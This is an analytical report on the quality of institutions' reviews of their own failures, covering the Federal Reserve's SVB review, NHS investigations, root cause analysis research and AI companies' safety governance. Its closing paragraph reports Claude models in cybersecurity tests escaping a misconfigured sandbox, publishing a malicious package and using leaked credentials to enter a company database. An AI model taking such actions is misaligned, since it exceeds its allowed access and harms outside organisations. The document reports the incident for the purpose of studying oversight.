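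Federal Reserve reviewers criticised their own colleagues after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. They found that supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's weaknesses as it grew, and had done too little about those they did find (Federal Reserve, 2023). Semafor called this a "damning assessment" of the Fed's own oversight (*Fed says it shares blame for Silicon Valley Bank's collapse*).

The reviewers also questioned individual judgements. One supervisory letter listed problems with the bank's credit-risk management, internal loan reviews and technology, and called its managers "reactive as opposed to proactive" in identifying some risks. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* says these concerns could have led supervisors to consider downgrading the bank's management. The Fed also published many supervisory documents that it normally keeps confidential, which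 allowed outsiders to check some of the reviewers' work.

These admissions are credible because they embarrassed the institution that made them. The explanation for the supervisors' weakness deserves more caution. In his covering letter, quoted in bankregblog's *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, Barr blamed "a shift in the stance of supervisory policy" that had reduced standards. Most of that shift had taken place under his predecessor, Quarles, and Barr had been in the job for less than eight months when the bank failed. His explanation may still have been right, but it was not an admission against his own interest.

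Insiders can be too hard on some people as well as too soft on others. A new leader has reason to find fault with the previous one, and staff who work for the new leader may notice which explanations he prefers. In the Federal Reserve's (2023) review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure, Michael Barr stated that he had overseen the review and that people uninvolved in supervising the bank had conducted it. Keeping the bank's supervisors off the team did not remove the conflict of interest created by a new leader overseeing the review.

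Aaron Klein of the Brookings Institution, speaking to American Banker, criticised the review for never mentioning that Silicon Valley Bank's chief executive, Greg Becker, had sat on the board of the San Francisco Fed, which supervised the bank. Klein did not show that Becker's board seat made the supervisors more lenient. But sceptical readers would obviously ask about it, and a review billed as "unflinching" should have discussed it.

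American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed on the Failure of Silicon Valley* praised the Fed's candour about its supervisors but objected that it blamed the 2018 changes to bank rules rather than inflation or its own tightening of financial conditions. Higher interest rates reduced the value of Silicon Valley Bank's bonds. However, Barr had asked for a review of regulation and supervision, so monetary policy was largely outside the reviewers' task. That division may be sensible, but it kept the Fed's most important decisions out of the review.

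In a June 2023 speech, Bowman complained instead that the Fed's supervision staff had prepared much of the work themselves and had relied on a limited number of interviews with unnamed people (Federal Reserve, 2023). She also said that the report was the work of one board member and that the others had not reviewed it before publication, according to Central Banking's *Fed’s Bowman questions Barr’s bank failures report*. A wider review might have corrected Barr's slant, but it would also have let governors who had voted for the looser rules, including Bowman, edit a report that criticised them, which makes this last objection weaker than it sounds.

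### Later verdicts on the same failure

Two bodies outside Barr's control also examined the failure. The Fed's inspector general reported in September 2023, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, also issued a report. According to American Banker, both identified the same basic problems at the bank as Barr's team had, including fast growth and uninsured deposits, which is some reassurance that the insiders got the facts right.

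The inspector general's account had a different emphasis. According to Banking Exchange's *Federal Reserve Should Have Scrutinized SVB's Interest Rate Risk*, supervisors had examined the bank's liquidity and capital planning but had not reviewed its exposure to rising interest rates, despite warnings about them. The inspector general recommended that the Fed reassess how it plans supervision of such banks so that supervisors respond to new risks in time.

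News reports treated the inspector general's review as nearly the same as Barr's account, but Davis Polk's *Silicon Valley Bank failure* (2023) disagreed. The law firm thought the inspector general was harder on the supervisory staff. In its reading, he blamed the looser rules for less intensive supervision only while the bank had between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets, and he did not blame a less assertive culture under Quarles. Davis Polk advises large banks, which would welcome that conclusion, so its reading may be slanted too.

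The outside firm Starling took the same side in its initial findings in 2026, concluding that neither the 2018 changes nor any directive from Quarles had caused the delays. It blamed staff who were afraid to act unless they were certain, and confusion over who could decide. NBC Palm Springs noted that Quarles had left the post in October 2021, before the weaknesses became most apparent. Warren accused the review of trying to "rewrite history", but the inspector general had apparently reached a similar view about Quarles three years earlier, when Barr was still in charge of supervision.

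Starling's review is not a strong independent confirmation. Its preliminary findings mainly assess the three earlier government reviews, according to Campbell (2026) in *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*, so it shares much of their evidence. Dennis Kelleher, who runs the advocacy group Better Markets, had predicted in American Banker that the report would support what Bowman was already saying in speeches. Democratic senators had similarly feared that its purpose was to shift blame, in a February 2026 letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2026).

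Barr's reviewers emphasised looser policy and Bowman's emphasised timid staff, so each sponsor received an explanation that suited them. Nobody has shown that either sponsor dictated the result, and both explanations could be partly true, since looser policy can make staff more timid. All the reviewers agreed that supervision had been inadequate and disagreed mostly about why. In this case at least, a reader could trust the insiders' account of what happened more than their account of its causes.

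Readers who accept the facts can still disagree about the remedy. In testimony to the House Oversight Committee (2023), a witness argued that examiners needed to direct the powers they already had at the main financial risks, and that the bank's failure did not simply call for tougher supervision or more rules.

### Hospitals that found no fault

Unlike the Fed, which reviewed a failure that nobody could deny, hospitals often have to decide whether there was a failure at all, and their record is worse. In 2015 the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, who handles complaints about the National Health Service (NHS) in England from patients and families dissatisfied with the local response, examined 150 investigations of alleged avoidable harm or death. The sample included both complaints she had upheld and complaints she had not, according to *Ombudsman finds variation in quality of NHS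 investigations into complaints*.

The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman's *A review into the quality of NHS complaints investigations* found that in 40% of cases the hospital's investigation was not good enough to establish what had happened. In 73% of the cases where the ombudsman found failings, the hospital had found none. When hospitals did find failings, they did not discover the reason in more than a third of cases. Yet 91% of NHS complaints managers were confident that an investigation could find out what had gone wrong.

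Given the 73% figure, a hospital's verdict of "no failings" is only weak evidence that there were none. Suppose that half of all such complaints involve a real failing and that hospitals never report a failing where there was none. Because hospitals with a real failing still clear themselves 73% of the time, the chance of a real failing after a hospital has cleared itself is 42%, only slightly below the original 50%. An admission of failure would be conclusive under these assumptions. Real hospitals sometimes accept blame wrongly, but they have much less incentive to do that than to clear themselves wrongly.

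It is not clear how much of this record was due to conflicts of interest. Cooper (2015), in *NHS hospitals 'too quick to absolve staff of blame'*, reported that clinicians who were not independent of the events carried out nearly half of the investigations, but the published figures do not compare their results with those of independent clinicians. Some of the problem was plainly poor work, which may lead investigators to miss a failing even when they have no colleague to protect. Crucial evidence, such as medical records or statements, was missing from 19% of the investigations.

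The hospitals also avoided many thorough investigations through how they classified events. MDDUS's *Hospital complaints poorly investigated* (2015) reports that they had not treated 20 of 28 cases of avoidable harm as serious incidents. A better investigator would not have helped in those cases unless someone had first classified them as serious incidents.

The sample probably makes hospitals look worse than they are. Families who received a good explanation had less reason to go to the ombudsman, so bad investigations would be overrepresented in her files. She also measured the hospitals against her own conclusions, which could be wrong. Rob Webster, who led an association of NHS organisations, pointed out in National Health Executive that a review by the hospital inspector, the Care Quality Commission, had found more good practice than poor, though he accepted that the NHS was inconsistent.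 Even so, a hospital's own verdict of "no failings" would be reassuring only if the 73% figure were far too high.

### The case for insiders

Insiders usually have better access. The Fed's staff could read internal messages and interview colleagues from the start, and finished their review within seven weeks. Starling began its outside review three years after the failure, and several former Fed employees refused to take part ("more than one, less than 10", its founder, Stephen Scott, told American Banker). The delay caused some of this difficulty, so a prompt outside review might have done better.

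Insiders also know what the documents mean. An outsider could read the letter about Silicon Valley Bank's managers without realising that its criticisms didn't match the rating they had received, but someone who had written such letters would notice at once. However, experience can make a bad habit seem normal, and an outsider may ask about something that every insider takes for granted.

Employees may speak more freely to a colleague who understands their work, especially if they expect an outside investigator to look for someone to blame. But some air traffic staff spoke to the National Transportation Safety Board only once they had retired or were about to, because they feared their own managers. Witnesses' willingness to talk probably depends on whether the person asking, or anyone who will see the answer, can punish them. Outsiders can sometimes reach people whom insiders neglected.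 Scott had spoken to several of Silicon Valley Bank's independent directors, whose side of the story he thought was missing from the earlier reports. Those directors have reputations to defend, so their evidence needs the same scrutiny as the supervisors'.

The final argument for insiders is that many outsiders depend on the organisation too. A consulting firm wants another contract, and an academic may want to see confidential data again. According to a letter from the Senate Banking Committee, Starling had reportedly asked for two extensions and was trying to renegotiate its contract on better terms while the review was under way. It also sells risk-management software and would presumably benefit from a good reputation among bank regulators. None of this shows that Starling changed its findings, but the firm had a reason to keep its client happy. Outside investigators whom an AI company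 such as OpenAI invites in after an incident have a similar reason if they hope to be invited back.

A permanent employee with a secure job may be freer to criticise than a consultant whose contract is about to end. This holds only if managers cannot retaliate through the employee's pay, promotion or next posting.

### Arrangements in between

The simplest compromise between using the line unit and hiring a consultant is to take reviewers from another part of the organisation, as the Fed did in 2023. These reviewers are not judging their own work, and they keep most of the access and knowledge that insiders have. But they still work for the same leaders, who may have decisions of their own to defend. For more independence, a hospital could ask clinicians from another hospital to investigate.

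An inspector general adds legal protection. The law required the Fed's inspector general to explain the failure of Silicon Valley Bank, so no one at the Fed, including Barr, could decide that one review was enough. That requirement is probably the main reason a second explanation was available within seven months.

The International Monetary Fund's Independent Evaluation Office is part of the Fund but reports to its executive board, so the managers who run the Fund's programmes do not control it. The international lenders' common standards support this independence by giving the board control of the evaluation budget and barring the head of evaluation from taking a staff job afterwards.

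These rules mainly address career risk, and they do so well for the head. Ordinary evaluators may still return to operating departments, so they have more reason to avoid offending people there. The board is not neutral either, because it approves the Fund's loans, so evaluators may have to criticise decisions made by the people who set their budget. Economists with the same training as the Fund's operating staff may also make the same mistakes, whomever they report to.

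Reporting to the board still looks better than reporting to the chief executive, because a failure usually involves management's decisions more directly than the board's. But this is an argument from incentives, and nobody has tested reporting to a board in the way that Duflo and colleagues tested the reform of audits. The office also has a stake in the conclusion of its own paper on why evaluators need independence.

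### Which kinds of independence matter most

The evidence is strongest for not letting the people under review choose or pay their reviewers. The Gujarat reform centred on this, and the laboratory results explain why good intentions are not enough without it. An organisation that cannot fully arrange this can at least stop the line unit's manager, and any leader whose own decisions are in question, from picking the review team or deciding its members' next jobs.

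The case for repeat checks is nearly as strong. They were part of the same successful experiment, and the ombudsman's study shows how many failings hospitals can miss when they check themselves. Repeat checks also take relatively little work, since a second team needs to repeat only some of the reviews, provided that the first team cannot predict which. "No failings" verdicts should be checked most because they are the least informative and insiders have little reason to reopen them.

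Support for the other kinds of independence comes from case histories and common sense. Full access to records seems essential, since the Fed's staff could hardly have written such specific criticism without it. Publishing the underlying documents lets critics check a review even if they distrust the people who wrote it. A separate reporting line is sensible, but NASA's safety office reported directly to the administrator and still lost much of its influence.

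The case for using outside staff is weakest when it is the only safeguard, because Gujarat's dishonest auditors were already outsiders. Outsiders may be more useful for challenging a shared assumption, if they think differently, as the French nuclear regulators did about cracked nozzles. An American consultant who agreed with the industry about leaks would have been as independent of the NRC as the French were, but would probably have seen no need for the French inspections.

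## Do post-failure reviews change practice?

Even an honest and accurate review does little good if nobody acts on it. Short discussions after a task help small teams perform better next time, at least in training. The evidence on larger reviews is much weaker. Researchers have often studied what hospital reviewers recommend, but seldom what the hospitals did in response, and almost never whether fewer patients came to harm.

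### From a report to fewer failures

A recommendation has to get through several steps before it can prevent another failure, and a study of one step cannot show what happened at the next.

| Step | What would show it | Why it may not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Report written | The report itself | Managers may ignore it |
| Recommendation accepted | A written commitment from whoever must act | They may postpone the work indefinitely |
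| Recommendation closed | A record that the action is complete | The action may have been only a memo or a class |
| Behaviour changed | Observation of staff at work | The new behaviour may not prevent the failure |
| Failures reduced | Fewer failures than in similar units without a review | Better luck or less reporting can look the same |

Organisations tend to measure closure because it is easy to count. *Implementation of the patient safety incident guideline in district health services* examined a reporting system at 16 hospitals and clinics in South Africa's Western Cape. In 2023 staff closed the most severe incidents in a median of four days. But the system relied mainly on changing how people behaved, and four days is rarely enough time for other kinds of change. The NTSB's success rate has the same limit because it is based on recommendations rather than accidents prevented.

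### Debriefs in small teams

The strongest evidence that reviewing past events improves performance comes from research on debriefs, also called after-action reviews, which the US Army has used for decades. In *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?*, Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013) combined 46 samples totalling 2,136 individuals or teams. They counted a discussion as a debrief only if the participants worked out lessons for themselves, talked about specific events, used more than one source of information and aimed to improve without punishing anyone.

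Debriefs improved performance by an average of 0.67 standard deviations, or 0.54 without three studies that had unusually large effects. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli call the larger figure a 25% improvement. This appears to mean that the average debriefed participant would outperform about 75% of people who had no debrief, compared with 50% if debriefs had no effect. It does not mean that participants made 25% fewer mistakes.

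In 29 of the samples, researchers only compared the same people before and after, so some of the improvement could have come from practice. However, the 17 samples with a control group showed a similar effect (0.72, or 0.52 without the unusually large results), so practice is unlikely to explain most of it. The effect varied more with the choice of measure, averaging 1.07 when someone rated performance subjectively and 0.58 when researchers used objective measures. Many studies also did not assign participants at random.

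Keiser and Arthur found an even larger effect of 0.79 in a later meta-analysis, according to Muñoz (2022). The two meta-analyses presumably share many studies, so the later one is only partly independent confirmation.

These results show that debriefs change behaviour, but mostly in conditions unlike those of a post-failure review. Forty of Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's 46 samples came from simulations. Teams averaged about five members, debriefs lasted about 18 minutes, and researchers mostly measured performance soon afterwards. The six samples from real work had an encouraging effect of 0.56, but people in a debrief can usually correct their own mistakes the next time they do the task. A review body has to persuade people who did not take part in the review and who may have to spend money or admit that they were wrong.

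Small teams may not need an outsider to lead a debrief. In *Within-team debriefing vs. instructor-led debriefing for simulation-based education* (Boet, Bould and colleagues, 2013), 40 operating-room teams went through a simulated crisis, a debrief and a further test. Teams that debriefed themselves improved about as much as those with an instructor. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found that debriefs with a facilitator were three times as effective as those without, but only two of their samples had no facilitator. Neither result is strong evidence on whether insiders can review a scandal, because participants' careers did not depend on a simulated crisis.

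The closest evidence on patients comes from emergencies such as cardiac arrest. *Debriefing to improve outcomes from critical illness* (Couper, Salman and colleagues, 2013) reportedly found that structured debriefs improved resuscitation and patients' short-term outcomes. This counts as fewer failures, though patients who do better in the short term may still not recover. Resuscitation is also a favourable case for debriefing, because hospital teams do it often and can quickly see whether it worked.

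### What hospitals recommend

Hospitals provide the largest body of evidence on reviews by whole organisations, because many must carry out a root cause analysis after a serious event. This structured inquiry traces a failure back to the conditions that produced it. Since 1997, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, has required one after the most serious events.

*Our current approach to root cause analysis* (Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues, 2017) examined 302 root cause analyses conducted between 2001 and 2008 at a 750-bed teaching hospital in New York state. Someone from the hospital's quality office led each review, with a team of six to eight that included senior doctors and nurses from the departments involved. The team usually met once or twice, interviewed the people concerned and finished within 30 to 60 days.

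The teams proposed solutions in only 106 cases, about a third. In the others, they had apparently decided that the care met the standard and needed no action. They may often have been right, since complications can follow good care, but the English ombudsman's findings about hospitals that cleared themselves are a reason for caution.

The 106 reviews produced 499 solutions. (The abstract's figure is 731, but the paper's average of 4.7 per review fits the lower number.) Training was the most common, at 20%, followed by process changes at 19.6% and reminders of an existing policy at 15.2%. After surgeons left a sponge inside a patient, one team decided that the policy for counting sponges was "effective as written" and proposed re-emphasising it at staff meetings. But the policy had just failed to catch a mistake, and people will keep making mistakes of that kind however often managers remind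 them of the policy.

Safety specialists grade actions by how much they depend on people remembering to do the right thing. *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?* explains a widely used scale from the US Department of Veterans Affairs:

- Strong actions change equipment or systems so that safety depends less on what people do. For example, a hospital could alter its electronic records so that only a senior doctor can authorise changes to the criteria for calling an emergency team.
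- Medium actions change policies or working practices, such as by giving the ward's short safety meetings a clearer structure.
- Weak actions, such as training, ask people to behave differently in the same conditions.

The FAA's removal of the dangerous part of helicopter Route 4 would count as a strong action because helicopters no longer fly there, while telling pilots to watch for airliners would count as a weak one.

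Hibbert, Thomas and colleagues (2018), in *Are root cause analyses recommendations effective and sustainable?*, applied the scale to all 227 reviews of the most serious events in public hospitals in Victoria, Australia, from 2010 to 2015. Of 1,137 recommendations, 8% were strong, 44% medium and 48% weak. In 72% of the reviews, the team made no strong recommendation.

*Our first review* (Kwok, Mah and Pang, 2020) graded recommendations from 214 reviews in Hong Kong's public hospitals. According to TapRooT's *Research on Root Cause Analysis Effectiveness in a Healthcare Setting*, 2% of the recommendations were strong and 82% weak. TapRooT sells a rival method, so it has an interest in reporting that hospitals do these reviews badly. Strong actions were rare in both Hong Kong and Victoria, though the gap between them may partly reflect how the researchers classified borderline actions.

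All three studies graded the solutions that reviewers proposed. The grades are predictions about what would work, based largely on engineering experience and expert judgement. Kellogg's team had earlier asked front-line staff and safety experts which types of solution were effective and lasting. That is a reasonable way to build a scale, but it does not test the scale. The team acknowledged that no trial had examined whether root cause analysis or the solutions it produces are effective.

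The research on debriefs also partly conflicts with this scale. Debriefs aim to change people's behaviour without changing their conditions, so they resemble weak actions, yet they have better experimental support than any of the strong ones. This is probably because debriefs help people with tasks they will soon repeat, whereas a reminder about sponges has to work years later, on a tired nurse who may never have heard it. Rejecting all training because it ranks as weak on the scale would be a mistake.

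### What happened to the recommendations

Very few studies track what happens to recommendations after the report. *Exploring the "Black Box" of Recommendation Generation* reviewed the research on how local healthcare investigations produce recommendations. In one study by Corwin and colleagues, local managers rated the effect of 277 completed actions. They said that 47.4% had made things "much better" and 37.0% "better", and they rated none "worse". These ratings show more than whether the actions were completed, but they are only the managers' opinions. If the managers had approved or made the changes themselves, they had the same conflict of interest as any line unit judging its own work.

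None of the studies in that review had comprehensive data on whether the incidents recurred. Kellogg and colleagues showed that surgeons at the New York hospital kept leaving objects inside patients despite repeated reviews, and blamed the quality of the reviews' solutions. They may well be right, but the hospital performed about 35,000 operations a year, and even a good solution would probably not have prevented every case. To show that the reviews failed, the researchers would need to know how many cases the hospital would have had without the reviews.

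Kellogg and colleagues also note that the rate of harm in healthcare has hardly changed despite years of effort. This is weak evidence against reviews, because hospitals investigate so little of the harm they cause. The government's *Review of patient safety across the health and care landscape* reports that around 3,000 of England's roughly 600 million patient contacts a year lead to a safety investigation. *How Were Patient Safety Incidents Responded to, Investigated, and Learned From* notes that preventable harm affects nearly one in 20 patients who receive medical care. Even excellent investigations could barely affect the overall rate of harm unless each one led to changes in many hospitals.

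Part of the trouble may be that reviewers run out of time. *Mind the gap between recommendation and implementation* cites research showing that investigators spend surprisingly little of their time on recommendations. If Shryock was right that remedies are harder to find than problems, they are giving little time to the harder task.

### Why almost any review can look successful

Suppose a hospital ward averages 10 incidents a year, and managers order a review after a year with 16. The next year it has 10. The managers will naturally credit the review for the 38% fall, but the same fall would have happened if the review had done nothing. A very bad year is usually partly bad luck, and the next year's luck is likely to be more ordinary. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

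If incidents happen independently and at a steady rate, a ward that averages 10 incidents a year has about a 5% chance of having 16 or more in a given year. A hospital group with 100 such wards should expect about five of them to have a year that bad by chance. Those five would average about 17 incidents in the bad year and about 10 in the next. If the group reviewed all five, it could report a fall of roughly 40% without having made any ward safer.

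The same variation can hide a review that worked. Suppose it reduced the ward's average from 10 incidents a year to 8. The yearly count would still typically differ from the average by about three, so the improvement couldn't be reliably detected in one ward. To have an 80% chance of detecting it with a year of data, researchers would need roughly 35 reviewed wards and 35 unreviewed ones, even if the wards were otherwise identical.

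Random assignment is the best solution. Researchers could take wards that had similarly bad years and randomly choose which to review immediately and which to review a year later. Luck would improve in both groups, so any extra improvement in the reviewed wards would probably come from the reviews. If researchers can't randomise, they can compare reviewed wards with wards that had an equally bad year but no review. They can also track incidents for many years before and after to see whether the bad year was part of a trend. At the very least, they should leave the year that triggered the review out of the baseline. The ward above would then show no improvement, going from its usual 10 to 10.

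A hospital can hardly refuse to investigate a death for the sake of an experiment, but it could randomly choose which less serious incidents to review. It could also investigate every case and randomly choose which recommendations get an independent follow-up. The Gujarat experiment shows that researchers can test an inspection system using random assignment.

Incident reports can be a misleading measure of harm. Staff who trust a review may report more incidents afterwards, so a good review could seem to make a ward more dangerous. Among the Western Cape facilities, the number of reports in 2023 ranged from none to 148, which probably reflects willingness to report as well as size and safety. Researchers would do better to check patients' records or count events that staff cannot easily omit, such as second operations to remove a sponge left in a patient.

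Debriefs are less exposed to regression to the mean, because teams in most experiments debrief whether or not they did badly.

### England replaces its rules

From 2010, England's National Health Service had a national policy on investigations called the Serious Incident Framework. According to *Closing investigations*, its criteria for a serious incident ran to almost two pages and focused mainly on harmful results. Every incident that met the criteria needed a further investigation, and hospitals had to finish the report on a serious, complex case within 60 working days.

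Critics complained that the old rules had created an industry of investigations with little evidence that they worked. *The Patient Safety Incident Response 5 Years On* (Couto and Welch, 2026) describes a consensus that the rules did not actively encourage learning. Tying the investigation to the amount of harm also invited a form of outcome bias, since a near miss can reveal as much as a death.

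The NHS introduced the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework in August 2022 and made it mandatory for trusts, its hospital and other care organisations, from autumn 2023. Investigators now look at how equipment, tasks, surroundings and organisation affected what people did, instead of searching for a root cause. Trusts must still investigate some types of event but can otherwise choose which incidents to study in depth, and they should involve patients and families. They now hold an after-action review for many incidents that would once have required an investigation. The research on debriefs gives some support for using these reviews, at least where the team involved can fix the problem itself.

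The freedom to choose also makes it easier for hospitals to avoid embarrassing investigations. They could already do this under the old rules by not classifying an event as a serious incident.

In *From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking*, Challinor, Bhandari and colleagues (2026) compared reports from one large mental health trust before and after the change. They randomly selected seven of the 28 comparable investigations the trust completed in a year under the old rules, and studied all seven it completed in a year under the new ones.

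| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Average quality score, out of 2 | 1.09 | 1.73 |
| Involvement of those affected, out of 2 | 0.86 | 2.00 |
| Recommendations in the seven reports | 57 | about 135 |
| Share in the weakest category | 82% | 89% |

The reports clearly improved by the framework's own standards. However, the scoring tool was designed for the new type of investigation, and the researchers who analysed the reports worked for the trust. The recommendations remained weak. The difference between 82% and 89% could easily be due to chance, and it is not evidence of improvement. The most common recommendation under both systems was to remind staff of an existing policy or standard. One recommendation in the new reports was that professionals "should demonstrate in-depth professional curiosity", but managers would have no way to check whether they had.

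One promising difference was that when the new reports recommended sharing what investigators had learned, they linked this to further action in 15 of 19 cases, compared with two of nine under the old rules. The two groups aren't fully comparable, though, because the new reports covered only deaths and homicides, while the old ones also covered incidents such as a medication error.

The weakest category in this study is also broader than the one Hibbert and colleagues used, because it includes policy changes. Strong actions may be harder to find in mental health care, where physical changes such as door alarms can help prevent suicide but don't address a patient's reasons for wanting to die.

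Elsewhere in England, the framework has been popular with staff but difficult to use. The national Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) interviewed its own investigators and teachers for *Investigating under the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework (PSIRF)*. They said that staff liked the move away from blame but often had nobody experienced to help them apply the new methods. By July 2025, 21,952 NHS staff had enrolled on HSSIB's introductory course and 6,598 had completed it. Some trusts had hired dedicated investigators, while staff at others had trained in their own time. HSSIB's recommendations included more and better training. It provides such training and interviewed nobody from the trusts, so its view of what they need may be somewhat skewed.

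Larger evaluations have focused on how trusts are adopting the framework. Response Study's *Work Package 3* surveyed organisations across England in late 2023 and again in mid-2025 about how they were implementing it. Health Innovation Network's *Piloting the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework (PSIRF) in General Practice (GP)* (2026) is a formative evaluation, meant to improve a programme while it is still being introduced. Neither design can show whether patients are safer.

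The charity Patient Safety Learning saw little sign in the 2025 NHS staff survey of progress on reporting incidents and speaking up about safety. More than 729,000 people answered the survey, but it covers the whole health service and cannot isolate the effect of the framework. By 2026, the evidence showed better reports at one trust and uneven adoption across the country, but it did not show whether the new framework had reduced harm.

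### What seems to help a recommendation work

Organisations that want results usually hear much the same advice, but little of it rests on measured results.

| Feature | Main support | Data or opinion? |
|---|---|---|
| An owner with a budget | Official guidance and interviews | Expert opinion |
| A deadline for the remedy | Reforms that stalled without one | Case histories |
| A design change instead of retraining | Engineering experience and expert ratings | Mostly expert opinion |
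| A later check of the effect | The Gujarat pollution audits | Data, but from a different setting |

The Victorian Department of Health advises hospitals to state in their action plans who is accountable. But an accountable person with no budget may be able to do little except send reminders and arrange classes. This could be one reason weak actions are so common, though the studies above did not test it.

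A deadline for the report does not set a deadline for the remedy. England's old 60-day limit required investigators to finish their reports, which may have encouraged them to choose remedies they could propose quickly. A remedy can still be delayed for years, as the US intelligence agencies' joint crisis report was in the 1970s. A strict deadline for the remedy risks encouraging staff to choose a weak action, because that is the easiest way to meet it.

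The argument for design changes is persuasive even without trials, because a machine that physically cannot deliver a fatal dose does not depend on anyone's memory. But a design change can cause new problems. For example, if only a senior doctor may alter the criteria for an emergency call, a junior doctor may have to wait for a senior doctor at night. Someone therefore has to monitor how staff use the new design and whether they work around it.

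Later checks have the best experimental support, because the reform that worked in Gujarat included repeat measurements. The NRC's follow-up programme also required a later check, but left it to the office responsible for the remedy, when a check by a different team would be more credible.

That team also needs to measure something that happens often enough. A hospital that leaves a sponge in one or two patients a year would wait a long time for proof that a remedy worked. It could instead observe a random sample of operations and record how often the sponge count was wrong and how often staff noticed the error before closing the wound.

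## How do AI companies review their own failures?

AI companies largely write their own rules about which failures to investigate and how, whereas English hospitals work under national rules. None of the leading AI companies appears to have a standing unit whose stated job is to re-examine past safety assessments, although one could exist unannounced. OpenAI and Anthropic divide the work among release committees, incident responders, alignment researchers and the staff who write risk reports. In 2026 these people published some frank accounts of what their models had done, but they wrote much less about why colleagues had thought the models, or the tests, were safe.

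### Committees that decide on releases

OpenAI's main internal body is the Safety Advisory Group. According to the *Preparedness Framework*, it consists of leaders from across the company, who recommend what safeguards a model needs before release. Executives can reject the advice. The members work for those executives, so they would be badly placed to review a release that the executives had approved.

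The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions and has become more independent since it began in May 2024. The Irish Times reported that its original members were three directors and six employees, including the chief executive, Sam Altman, whom OpenAI (2024) listed among the directors leading the committee. OpenAI later made it an independent oversight committee under Zico Kolter, who runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The Decoder did not list Altman among the members of the new committee.

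The committee now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that appoints the directors of OpenAI's business. The committee can require safeguards and halt a release, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that follows the company's restructuring. Kolter testified in the court case between Elon Musk and Altman that the committee had delayed some releases. The OpenAI Foundation has since added Paul Christiano, who worked on AI standards for the US government.

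This committee could credibly order a post-mortem because it does not answer to OpenAI's executives. But its known interventions came before releases. If it had allowed the release of a model that later failed, the post-mortem would also cover the committee's own decision.

Kumari writes in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that specialist teams at Google DeepMind try to get round the safeguards on its Gemini models, and automated tests check the models' answers. Both methods can reveal weaknesses in a model, but they do not explain why staff missed earlier ones.

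### The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team

OpenAI's Preparedness team would have been a natural choice to run post-failure reviews. In its first Preparedness Framework, OpenAI made the team responsible for evaluating and forecasting severe risks, reporting regularly to the Safety Advisory Group, and running safety drills.

In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its AI risk team at the end of July and spread the team's work among existing teams. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) reported that a spokesperson denied this and said the company still had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to the head of safety, Saachi Jain.

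The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reports that nobody disputes the new arrangement, in which senior staff within existing teams handle areas such as biological and cyber risk. The two accounts differ largely on whether those people still amount to a team. They share a manager, which supports OpenAI's version, but Dylan Scandinaro, who had run Preparedness, moved to a narrower job studying AI that improves itself.

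The Next Web also gave an argument for the change, that specialists who sit beside the engineers may see problems sooner and get them fixed more easily. The arrangement could well improve the next assessment, but it makes reviewing the last one harder, because the people who know most about each risk now work closely with those whose judgement they would have to question.

### Anthropic's risk reports

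Anthropic has something closer to a duty to review its past conduct. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a set of voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, it publishes a risk report every three to six months. Each report must discuss how the company's safeguards have departed from their previous description and whether it missed any of its safety goals. It must also cover certain decisions to use powerful models inside the company between reports, including how staff made them and whether they still appear reasonable given what the company has since learned.

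That last test combines two questions, whether the decision was sound on the evidence available at the time and whether it should now be reversed. A sound decision may still need reversing because of something discovered later, so a report that gives only one answer would invite outcome bias. The policy also includes no explicit question about whether the authors' previous risk rating was right.

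In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that the filters meant to stop its models from helping someone build a biological weapon had not covered certain contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026. The Next Web put the number of conversations at 133 million in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the personal blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic then retroactively changed its rating for known types of chemical and biological weapon.

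This did correct a past assessment, but later reviewers will struggle to score either version because Anthropic expresses these ratings in words. For example, its rating for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings rose from "very low" in February to "low" in August.

Anthropic's specialists draft the report and other staff criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, usually receive the report and the staff's criticism only after that decision. But they have to approve the decision if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks other companies are already creating.

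Anthropic must seek an outside review only when a report covers a model that meets the company's threshold for automating AI research and the report's public version leaves out important information. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* calls the first condition "a very high bar". According to Anthropic's history of the policy, the trust has also been able to request a review since April 2026, and it must approve the reviewers. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with its staff, and their income should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. These safeguards apply only if a review takes place, but they are better than those the Federal Reserve had when it hired Starling.

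Anthropic staff can anonymously report suspected breaches of the policy. They can choose who receives the report, including an executive who does not work under the Responsible Scaling Officer. Complaints about that officer can go to a board member. The board receives quarterly updates on all reports, including those the company could not substantiate.

About once a year, an outside firm also checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures. The check explicitly excludes "substantive outcomes", so a badly mistaken assessment could pass if Anthropic followed those procedures.

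### Anthropic revises its own explanation

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests. In these tests, a model tries to retrieve a secret piece of text from a target machine. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in the test environments, which an outside partner had built, left the connection open. One model, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. The model then used credentials leaked from one of those systems to enter a security company's database.

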